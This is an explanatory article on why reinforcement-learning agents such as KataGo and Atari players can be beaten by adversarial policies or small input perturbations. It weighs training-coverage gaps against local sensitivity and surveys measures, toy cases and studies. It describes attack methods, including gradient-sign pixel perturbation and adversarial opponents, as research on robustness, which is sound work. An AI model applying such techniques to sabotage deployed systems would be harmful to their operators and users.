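# Limited training coverage and local input sensitivity as explanations of adversarial failure

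## What are the two explanations of why a trained agent can be tricked?

Computer programs that learn by practice can become extremely good at a task and still fail badly and repeatably against someone who sets out to make them fail. The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to play against KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo ran at superhuman settings, although the second program plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

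Researchers have two main explanations for failures like this. The attacker may have led the program into situations that its training rarely or never included, which is a coverage gap. Or small changes to situations the program knows well may cause it to make wrong decisions, which is local sensitivity. A program with either fault can still play excellently in ordinary games. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who created KataGo, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

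### What an agent learns, and from what

An agent is a program that chooses actions one after another. The state is the situation it faces at one moment; in Go, this is the board position and move history. The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose an action in each state. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) write $\pi: S \to A$ for a policy that assigns one action to each state, and $\pi: S \to \Delta(A)$ for a policy that assigns a probability to every action. In the second case, the agent samples an action from these probabilities. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights.

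An image classifier learns from a fixed collection of pictures, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) gathers its own examples as it acts. Huang and colleagues point out that the choice of training algorithm, and even the random initial weights, therefore affect which states the agent meets. How often each state came up during training is called the training state distribution, and it results from how the agent happened to play rather than from anyone's direct choice.

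### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group (diagonal contact doesn't count). The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board.

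An eye is an empty space that a group completely surrounds. A group with a single one-point eye can still die, because the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then capture the group by playing in the eye. Two separate eyes make a group safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When neither of two entangled groups has two eyes, survival often depends on which runs out of liberties first, so miscounting liberties can lose a game. A group may also form a ring around enemy stones. Rings have no special status in the rules, but they are the basis of the cyclic attack, the strategy that beat KataGo.

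A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, but programs need an automatic procedure. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the one that KataGo's training used most often. The program first removes stones that are provably dead. Each occupied point then belongs to the colour of its stone, and an empty region belongs to a colour only if it borders no stones of the other. White receives a few extra points for moving second, and the larger total wins.

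### Self-play, search and visits

KataGo follows the general method of AlphaZero, which learned to play chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). One neural network takes in a position $s$ and gives two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output $v$ estimates how the game will end. These are often called the policy network and the value network, though the two usually share most of their weights.

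The program chooses its move by Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. On the way down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average value of the positions it has already examined beneath that move. The other is a bonus, proportional to the move's policy probability, that shrinks as the program examines more positions there. At the end of the path, the program adds a new position, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages above it. After a set number of these steps, it generally plays the move it has examined most.

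The number of positions the program searches per move is called its visits, and more visits make it play better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo version they attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the network to guide where it looks and to evaluate each new position. An error that the network makes consistently across a family of positions can therefore persist even with a lot of search.

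Training runs on self-play: the agent plays against itself, with search on both sides. It then adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which in AlphaZero is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), so the first term penalises wrong forecasts. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ (not the policy function in this formula) holds the move probabilities that the search produced, and the second term pulls the network's probabilities towards them. The last term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets. The opponent is also always exactly as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises at a suitable pace without anyone planning it.

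The loss is computed only on positions that arose in those games. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of roughly $10^{172}$ possible states in Go, and self-play can visit only a tiny fraction of them. The network has to generalise to the rest.

### Altering what the agent sees, and playing against it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a model err. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers found that they could add noise too faint for a person to notice and change the label a network gave to a picture. Huang and colleagues carried the attack over to agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. For each pixel, their method calculates whether brightening or darkening it would count against the action the agent currently favours, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

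$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

In this formula $x$ is the image, $y$ marks the favoured action, $J$ measures how far the policy departs from that action, and $\eta$ is the change to the image. The game itself does not change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. Converting the image to an ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change that small.

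An attacker who does this needs access to the agent's input, somewhere between the camera and the network. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, object that real attackers seldom have that access. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't make a building vanish from its camera image. Their alternative is the adversarial policy, an opponent trained to make one particular agent (the victim) fail, using only actions that the shared environment allows. They freeze the victim so that it no longer learns, which makes it part of the environment from the adversary's side. The two-player game then becomes a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied to. Freezing is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it before use.

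Wang and colleagues used the same arrangement in Go. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it had no access to the weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Either explanation could apply to an attack that alters images or to one by a hostile opponent. An opponent making legal moves might exploit a coverage gap by steering the game into a bizarre position, or local sensitivity by steering it into a familiar position with a single stone out of place. Adding carefully computed noise to an image might exploit local sensitivity, but the altered image is also, in one sense, something the agent never saw in training, so limited coverage could explain the failure too.

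### Exploitability

How vulnerable an agent is can be measured without knowing the cause. Let $u(\alpha, \nu)$ be the average result that an opponent $\alpha$ achieves against the agent $\nu$, and let $u^*$ be the game's minimax value, the result that the opponent's side would get if both players were perfect. The exploitability of $\nu$ is

$$\max_\alpha u(\alpha, \nu) - u^*,$$

or in words, what a best-responding opponent gains beyond the game's fair value.

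Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability differs from ordinary skill. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the fair value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because an opponent can choose paper every time. But the same player wins every game against someone who always chooses scissors. A long run of wins against similar opponents is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability.

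Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game the size of Go, but any adversary that works gives a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the fair value is one half. One of the adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. This was disappointing, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and it was reasonable to hope that a program as strong as KataGo would come close.

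### Coverage gaps

Someone who has driven only on dry roads for twenty years might brake hard the first time they hit black ice. Braking hard had always been a good habit, and nothing in those years gave them a reason to learn another.

For a trained agent the reasoning runs as follows. Training reduces the average error over the states that came up, so an error confined to states that almost never came up costs almost nothing, and training exerts almost no pressure to remove it. An attacker is under no obligation to respect that average and can head straight for the neglected states. Self-play seems especially prone to this, because both players have the same habits and neither will steer the game towards something that neither of them does. Gleave and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training against adversarial policies could improve on ordinary self-play for this reason: such opponents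 go after weaknesses that a succession of similar opponents leaves undiscovered. Five years later Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a study from Gleave's group, named diversity in training as one of two key gaps to close. (The other was that defences against one attack generalise poorly to the next.)

The idea also has supporters outside that group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the KataGo study, used the adversary's strategy to beat a top program in 14 games out of 15. Commenting on that result in *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled that he had long wondered how well Go programs would cope with strange styles of play outside their training set. Marcus also quotes a message from Gleave, who wrote that the team began with a hand-built position that KataGo "totally misevaluates", and that finding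 an attack after that "wasn't that hard".

### Local sensitivity

A teacher who has marked thousands of essays on the same novel might give one a high mark, then give the same essay a low mark when it comes back in a different typeface. The teacher has plenty of experience with essays like this, but the mark depends on the typeface, which should not affect it.

A simple calculation shows how a network could have this fault. Suppose its output were a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the output rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each input contributes very little, but there are many inputs. The Atari agents took in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the combined effect equals that of switching about 28 average pixels between black and white, each in the most damaging direction.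 Huang and colleagues note that real networks, though not weighted sums, often behave like them over surprisingly large regions of input space, which is why such a crude attack succeeds.

The definition of local sensitivity requires that the small change leave the right answer the same. This condition is easy to meet with images but awkward in Go. Faint noise on a screen does not move the ball in a game of Pong, but one extra stone on a Go board may take a group's last liberty, in which case the agent's decision should change.

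### Why the difference matters

The two explanations imply different fixes. If gaps in coverage cause the failure, the agent needs wider experience. Its developers might start some self-play games from the neglected positions, or train it against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself; Tseng and colleagues discuss both. If local sensitivity is the cause, wider experience may not fix the failure, because the agent's training already covered the situations in which it fails. It needs a smoother decision function, one whose output changes little when the input changes in ways that don't matter. Developers could encourage this by penalising the network during training whenever its output differs sharply between an input and its near neighbours.

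After a wrong diagnosis, developers might keep adding new positions to the training of an agent that is actually unstable on the old ones, or smooth a Go network until it overlooks the single stone that decides a fight. Huang and colleagues propose a popular remedy, adding perturbed images to the training data, which gives the agent new states to learn from and also pushes it to treat neighbouring images alike. Its success alone therefore wouldn't show which of the two faults the agent had.

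## What would each explanation predict, and how could the two be told apart?

The coverage-gap explanation depends on what counts as "rarely", and the local-sensitivity explanation on what counts as "small". Both terms need numerical definitions before the explanations can be tested.

### Measuring coverage

The most direct way to measure coverage is by frequency. Let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the share of training positions that were exactly state $s$. A coverage gap is a region where $d_{\text{train}}$ is zero or close to it. Calculating this takes the training records, which outsiders don't always have. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) offers a substitute that needs only the environment. It calls a state on-policy if the finished agent reaches it by its own play with more than a tiny probability, off-policy if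 only some other way of playing from the same start would reach it, and unreachable if it makes sense under the environment's rules but no way of playing leads there. An opponent in Go can only bring about reachable states, because the game starts from an empty board and every move is legal. These categories don't show which states the agent saw in training, because it may have passed through many off-policy states early on, before it learned to avoid them.

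A frequency treats a position that differs from a familiar one by a single irrelevant stone as completely new. The distance to the nearest visited state,

$$\min_{s' \in D} \|s - s'\|,$$

where $D$ is the set of training states, does not have this problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use a more forgiving version for altered pictures. They take the original picture's 50 nearest neighbours and measure how far the altered picture lies from the flat surface that these span. A picture that falls between known examples then counts as covered even if it matches none of them.

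Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything for itself, supplies a third measure. If $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often a policy $\pi$ would produce that pair, the concentrability coefficient is

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies this ratio to the optimal policy alone. The coefficient $C$ is 1 if the optimal policy produced the data, and infinite if the optimal policy does something that the data never contain. Earlier work required a bound on the ratio for every policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the single-policy condition substantially weaker, since a bound for all policies forces the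 data to cover every state and action. In the simplest setting in the 2021 paper, a single choice among actions with noisy rewards, the learner's shortfall shrinks like $\sqrt{C/N}$ with $N$ examples once $C$ is at least 2. A ratio four times as large then requires four times as much data for the same shortfall. When the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that collected the data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

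The same ratio can describe an attack. Put the states that come up in attack games on top and the training states underneath:

$$C_{\text{att}} = \max_s \frac{d_{\text{att}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}.$$

If $\ell(s) \ge 0$ is the agent's error in state $s$, replacing each $d_{\text{att}}(s)$ with the larger quantity $C_{\text{att}}\, d_{\text{train}}(s)$ gives

$$\sum_s d_{\text{att}}(s)\,\ell(s) \;\le\; C_{\text{att}} \sum_s d_{\text{train}}(s)\,\ell(s).$$

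An agent that errs in one training state out of 1,000 can err in at most three out of 1,000 under an attack with a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 30,000, the bound allows any failure rate, but the agent may still generalise well to states it never met.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the usual coefficient exactly from data, because the optimal policy is unknown, and lists approximations such as estimated density ratios. This obstacle is smaller for an attack, because researchers can record as many attack games as they like and only have to estimate how common the states in those games were in training.

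### Coverage in two-player games

For a single agent, data that cover one good way of behaving can be enough. Games against an opponent require more, and Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show why with a very small example. Row wants a high number and Column wants a low one, and they move at the same time:

| | Column plays $b_1$ | Column plays $b_2$ |
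|---|---|---|
| Row plays $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays $a_2$ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data contain every cell except the bottom left. The best moves are $a_1$ and $b_1$ if the missing number is 0, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ if it is 1. Both pairs are in the data, but no amount of data from these three cells would distinguish the two games. Whatever strategies an algorithm outputs, the two players' exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games.

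Cui and Du prove that the data must include each player's equilibrium strategy (the one no opponent can exploit) played against everything the other player might do. In a payoff table, this means the whole row and column through the equilibrium cell, which *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) pictures as a cross. The same paper describes easier cases in which covering one best response is enough, so the full cross is required only in the worst case.

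The negative result also holds for games in which the players take turns. It concerns fixed data, whereas an agent can explore during self-play, so it does not prove that self-play must leave gaps. But the players in self-play share habits, so their games mostly cover the centre of the cross, while an adversary moves out along one of its arms. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) contains a likely example. An agent that scored 240 with itself scored 4.6 with a partner that was trained to expose its weaknesses but prevented from simply sabotaging the game. The agent had learned to move around its partner clockwise, and it failed when the partner did not do the same.

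Good coverage doesn't guarantee correct learning either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers learners that use one formula for all states, as a neural network does, instead of a separate entry for each state. Even if the right formula is available to the learner, a low concentrability coefficient doesn't ensure that the learner can accurately estimate a policy's value from a reasonable number of examples.

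### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose an agent decides correctly in state $s$. Its sensitivity there depends on the smallest change that causes an error while leaving the right answer alone:

$$r(s) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \pi(s+\delta) \neq y(s+\delta) \ \text{and}\ y(s+\delta) = y(s)\}.$$

Here $y(s)$ is the right decision and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change. A small $r(s)$ means high sensitivity.

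The condition that the right answer must stay the same when the input is altered is easy to forget. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count any change of decision, whether or not the right answer has changed. This matters little when the changes to the input are too faint to see. For pictures, Stutz and colleagues explicitly require the original label to remain the most probable one given the altered picture. For agents, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) builds the condition into the set-up. The attacker changes only what the agent observes, within a set $B_\varepsilon(s)$ around the true state. The environment continues from the true state, so the best action in that state stays the same.

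Any successful attack shows that $r(s)$ is no larger than the change it used. To show that $r(s)$ is no smaller than some number, one needs to know how steep the agent's scores are. Let $g$ be the margin, meaning the score of the chosen answer minus the score of its closest rival. The local Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ within a distance $R$ of $s$. The decision can't flip until the margin falls to zero, and the margin can't fall faster than $L$ per unit of change. No change smaller than $\min(g(s)/L,\, R)$ can flip it, then. A margin of 1 and a slope of 20 give a safe distance of 0.05 (provided $R$ is at least that large). Weng and colleagues estimate $L$ for large image networks by sampling slopes around an input and using the statistics of extremes to infer the steepest.

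A steep slope is a fault only where a small change to the input doesn't change the right answer. In Go, a single stone can decide a fight, and a network that barely responded to such a stone would have the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which the decision stays the same even though a small change has altered the right answer.

### Three toy cases

A hypothetical agent sees one number, $x$, and has to answer yes or no. In training, $x$ was always between −10 and 10, and the right answer was yes whenever $x$ was positive. The agent learned to use $x$ as its score and to answer yes when the score is positive. But above $x = 10$, outside the training range, the right answer is no.

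At $x = 12$ the agent makes the wrong decision, with a score of 12 in its favour. The training frequency there is zero, so the ratio of attack frequency to training frequency is infinite, and the nearest visited state is at least 2 away. The slope is only 1, so moving to 11.9 or 12.1 does not change the decision, and flipping it would take a move of 12. This failure is purely a coverage gap, because the training data are consistent both with a rule that reverses and with one that doesn't. In the same way, the three known cells of the payoff table did not determine the fourth.

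Now suppose that training included an example at every hundredth from 0 to 10 and that the right answer is always yes, but the example at $x = 5$ was mislabelled as no. The agent fits every example exactly and joins them with straight lines, so its score is +1 almost everywhere, drops to −1 at $x = 5$, and is back at +1 by 5.01. The slope has magnitude 200 on each side of the dip. The agent fails at 5.004 and succeeds at 5.006. Local sensitivity alone explains this failure, because no input in the range is more than 0.005 from a training example.

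One dip affects only 0.1% of inputs. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the errors are evenly spread, random inputs still fail only 1% of the time, but every input is within half a unit of a failure. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues prove a general version in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose the data fall into small clumps, each with a single correct label. Given enough examples, some of them mislabelled at random, every clump will probably contain a mislabelled one. Any model that fits the data perfectly, including the wrong labels, can then be fooled on every input in those clumps by moving the input no farther than the clump's width. By their formula, with 100 equally common clumps and 1% of labels wrong, about 92,000 examples give at least a 99% chance of this.

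More data of the same quality does not prevent adversarial failure. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that, for some methods that fit noisy data exactly, the total size of the dips becomes negligible as the data grow, but the dips also come arbitrarily close to every input, so average accuracy improves while the worst case gets worse.

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled images, and networks trained with more label noise were easier to attack. In self-play, the final result serves as the label for every position in a game, so one late blunder can label all the earlier positions with the wrong winner. But label noise can't fully explain why real networks are vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing the noise was not enough to make their networks robust, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation,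 and label noise* (2022) found that naturally occurring labelling mistakes do less damage than uniformly random ones.

In the last toy case the agent sees two numbers, $x$ and $z$. The right answer depends only on the sign of $x$, and $z$ was always 0 in training. The agent's score is $w_x x + w_z z$, with both weights starting at random values. Training changes a weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which for $w_z$ is

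$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial w_z} = \frac{\partial l}{\partial(\text{score})} \cdot z = 0.$$

The weight on $z$ therefore never changes. Suppose it started at 20 and $w_x$ settled at 1, so the score is $x + 20z$. The point $(1, 0)$ correctly scores 1, but $(1, -0.1)$ scores −1, which is wrong because $x$ is still positive.

This failure meets both definitions. Training never included a nonzero $z$, so there is a coverage gap. A change of just over 0.05 flips a correct decision without altering the right answer, so there is also local sensitivity. The slope exists because of the gap. Either kind of fix would work. Varied values of $z$ in the training data would give the weight a gradient that pushes it towards zero. A penalty on large weights, like the $c\|\theta\|^2$ in AlphaZero's loss, would also shrink it towards zero, without new data.

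Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that something similar happens in a simple kind of neural network. Their inputs have $d$ dimensions, but the training data never vary in $\ell$ of the possible directions. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the slope in the unused directions is at least

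$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ of the network's $m$ units are active for the input in question. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, that is about 0.35. This may sound modest, but typical inputs get longer as $d$ grows while the network's margin grows much more slowly, so the change that flips the answer becomes small relative to the input. Under stronger conditions Melamed and colleagues prove that such a change exists and that the same one works on many inputs. Smaller initial weights or a large enough penalty on weights make the network more robust.

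The proof depends on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace and on training only the first layer. Larger networks may behave better. According to *How to track your tangent space* (2026), the data could in principle leave slopes in unvisited directions arbitrary, but in practice the training process and weight penalties constrain them.

### Six tests

The toy cases suggest what to look for when the true rule and the training history are less clear.

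| Test | Prediction if the cause is a coverage gap | Prediction if the cause is local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Try odd inputs that nobody optimised to cause failure | Many fail | Few fail, and finding failures takes a targeted search |
| Check how often similar states came up in training | Rarely or never | Often |
| Make small edits to a failing input that preserve the right answer | The failure persists | Many edits restore the right decision |
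| Add training data from around the failure | Performance recovers across the region | Individual failures disappear, but others remain nearby |
| Try the attack on independently trained agents | It works if their training had the same gap | It works poorly, unless they share the data or design behind the fault |
| Give the agent more search | Little improvement until the search gets beyond the region | Rapid improvement, as most neighbouring positions get correct values |

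For the first test, Witty and colleagues suggest several ways to produce odd inputs without searching for failures. A researcher can make the agent take a few random actions and then hand back control, or start it partway through a game that a human or another agent was playing. Unreachable states require changes to the simulator, such as adding or removing an enemy. Witty and colleagues measure how well the agent copes by comparing the score it forecasts from a state with the score it then achieves. This distinguishes an agent that misjudges a state from one in a hopeless position, because a forecast of zero is correct if no player could score from there.

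The third test probably distinguishes the two explanations best. All the neighbours of $x = 12$ fail, whereas most of the neighbours of $x = 5.004$ succeed. But resetting $z$ to 0 in $(1, -0.1)$ also restores the right decision, so a successful edit shows local sensitivity without ruling out a gap in training coverage.

Recovery after extra training is also weak evidence of a gap in the original training, particularly if the extra training was broad. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) trained agents to walk to the centre of a small cross-shaped grid whose background colour depended on the starting point. An agent that trained mostly on the direct routes could use the colour to choose its move, and it failed when the colour was new. An agent that began each episode by exploring saw each colour paired with many different moves, and it coped with new colours even though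 its training never included them. The extra experience helped by removing a wrong response to colour, not by covering the states where the first agent failed.

Transfer is the least informative of the six. Any agent that fits a straight line to the same data will make the same mistake at $x = 12$. An agent whose weight on $z$ happened to start at −20 would not fail at $z = -0.1$, although its training had the same gap. Two agents trained on the same mislabelled example could also share a dip.

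Search is also hard to interpret because it examines positions that could follow from the current one, rather than positions similar to it. If a capture is three moves away, a modest search may reach it and correct the network's error, whatever its cause. If the capture is 50 moves away, a consistent error can persist despite many extra visits.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, ran several of these tests on agents that play Overcooked, a cooking game. Before each game they placed up to three objects in the kitchen, such as an onion on a counter. In one layout, self-play agents scored about 342 without interference, 88 after random placements and 37 after placements chosen to disrupt them. Random placements lowered scores more when they excluded those common in ordinary play. Attacks designed for one agent lowered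 other agents' scores less than the target's, but more than random placements did. Training from varied starting kitchens raised the score under attack to 221, compared with 103 for a method designed to resist small input changes.

Wang and Liu conclude that the agents fail in states outside their training experience, and the damage from random placements supports this conclusion. But chosen placements did more damage than random ones, as local sensitivity predicts, and both kinds of defence helped. An extra onion may also change the best action. The experiment is good evidence for a coverage gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is the only cause.

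### What blurs the tests

Wang and Liu measure distance by counting the objects they placed, so placing three onions is a small change. The same three onions might be a large change if distance were measured by how often such kitchens occur in ordinary play. Both definitions depend on the choice of measure, because it determines which states count as near the training data, for coverage, and which changes count as small, for sensitivity.

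Whether the failure at $(1, -0.1)$ looks like a small change along a steep slope or a large change along a gentle one depends on the units of $z$. If the designer had recorded $z$ in different units, with $z' = 20z$, the trained agent's score would be $x + z'$ and the failing point would be $(1, -2)$. The slope in the unvisited direction would then be 1 and the failing point would be 2 away from the training data, as at $x = 12$. The agent and its mistakes would be the same.

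Frequencies have a related problem when inputs vary continuously. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the rule for changing coordinates,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, no value is more typical than any other. If we record $x^2$ instead, the density at the point that was $x = 0.01$ is 100 times the density at $x = 1$. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point almost any density. The ratio of two densities at the same point doesn't change, because the new coordinates multiply both by the same factor. This is a good reason to prefer the concentrability ratio to raw rarity.

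Go positions are discrete, so changing units can't alter their probabilities, but someone still has to decide which positions count as the same kind. Rotated boards should presumably count as one position. It is less clear whether two boards belong together if both contain ring-shaped groups but differ in every other way. Counting the stones that differ doesn't answer this, since one stone can kill a group while ten stones in a finished corner change nothing.

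If only exact matches count as inside the training data, almost every input is outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a looser standard, counting an input as inside if it is a weighted average of training examples, and reaches much the same result. For inputs spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new input is likely to meet this standard only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training examples, which is 11 trillion for $d = 100$. Almost no new photographs meet the standard, yet image classifiers handle most of them well. So the input being outside the training data explains very little about why an agent failed on it, because the agent also often succeeds on such inputs.

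Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a trained network's internal activity varies in far fewer dimensions than the input has, and that most test inputs do fall inside the training data in that smaller space. He also found that other measures of an input's closeness to the training data predict accuracy better than whether it falls inside or outside. Coverage may therefore matter a great deal if it is measured in the network's internal activity. But if the network's internal features are faulty, distances measured with them will be faulty too.

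The attack ratio also depends on how finely states are grouped. The inequality for attack ratios implies that $C_{\text{att}}$ is at least the error rate under attack divided by the error rate in training. If an agent errs once in 1,000 training states and half the time under attack, the ratio is at least 500, whatever the cause. Even the mislabelled example at $x = 5$ gives a high ratio. An attacker who always picks inputs inside the dip is using a region that holds 0.1% of the training range, so the ratio is 1,000. If the researcher counts in intervals one unit wide, it falls to 10. A high ratio is therefore informative only if the researcher has grouped states by something other than the agent's failure on them.

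The two explanations don't cover every possibility. Suppose the right answer is yes only when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the agent can represent only rules with a single threshold. It may train on millions of examples from across the range of $x$ and still be wrong on one side of the interval. The inputs it gets wrong are common in training, small edits to them mostly leave the answer wrong, and more data won't remove the errors. An agent with this pattern of results can't represent the right rule, and has neither a coverage gap nor excessive local sensitivity.

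## Do agents fail on ordinary positions that nobody chose to trick them?

An attacker searches for failures, so a successful attack shows that failures exist but not how common they are. Researchers measure how common they are by testing agents in states chosen without knowing whether the agent would fail there. If 1% of such states cause errors, an attacker who tries them at random has an even chance of finding one within 69 attempts. If almost none do, a successful attack depends mostly on the search. The failure rate also helps identify the cause, because a gap in training coverage should produce many errors outside the states the agent usually reaches, even when nobody is looking for them.

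### One filled line in a video game

Witty and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2018. Their agents played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, from the screen image. The player walks around a grid of line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. Amidar always starts the same way, so the researchers built a copy in which they could change the starting position.

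The off-policy states (reachable, but off the agent's usual path) came from 10 or 20 random actions or from games that humans or other agents had begun. The unreachable states were made before play began by randomly filling in one to four segments, adding a segment, moving the player, or moving or removing enemies. Unreachable states generally hurt the agent's performance more than off-policy ones. In one example, filling in a single segment out of 88 cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent with slightly less to do. The most harmful changes were filled segments and new starting places, after which the agent mostly stood still.

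These altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, and agents trained from random starting places earned 90%. The original agents predicted how well they would do about right in ordinary games, but were too optimistic in off-policy and unreachable states.

Playing the original game can never produce the altered starting positions, so they necessarily lie in a coverage gap. But filling one segment out of 88 is also a small change, and it gives the agent no reason to stand still. The agent resembles the toy agent whose input $z$ was always 0 in training. No game had ever started with a filled segment, so nothing in training controlled how the network would respond to one. Two other results point to coverage. The agents did worst in the states farthest from their training states, as measured by the network's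 internal activity. And when Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled in every altered version.

The weakness seen in the networks of 2018 has persisted in newer agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari games and used them to test agents trained with several methods. The agents scored far worse on the simplified games than on the originals they had trained on, but humans did not.

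### Taking over from another agent

An opponent can't bring about an unreachable state, so errors in reachable ones matter more for adversarial play. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested reachable states by training 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot, then having each agent take over partway through another agent's successful run. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a standard learning method, fell in 3.9% of ordinary tests and in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. The robot could still be kept upright from these states, since the agents that had reached them rarely fell when they carried on.

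Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents visited and saw almost no overlap, even between agents that had learned by the same method. Each agent had settled on its own way of holding the robot upright. This fits the coverage explanation. If local sensitivity were the main cause, training against small disturbances should have helped a lot, but the results were mixed. On the humanoid, agents with such training fell in 63.2% of takeovers from PPO agents, compared with 81.6% without it. On a simpler two-legged robot, they fell in 75.1%, slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents (70.1%).

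But unfamiliar states don't always cause failure. When one PPO agent took over a four-legged robot from another, the robot fell only 3.5% of the time, even though different agents visited different states there too. A four-legged robot is hard to tip over, so an agent can respond badly and still recover.

An agent can also fail in states that it handled well earlier in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed this with a small maze. A signal at the entrance is green or purple, and the agent has to remember it and go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it is on a path, its location indicates the colour, so the network can ignore the signal and still reach the correct goal every time. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one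 path to the other, it went to the wrong goal.

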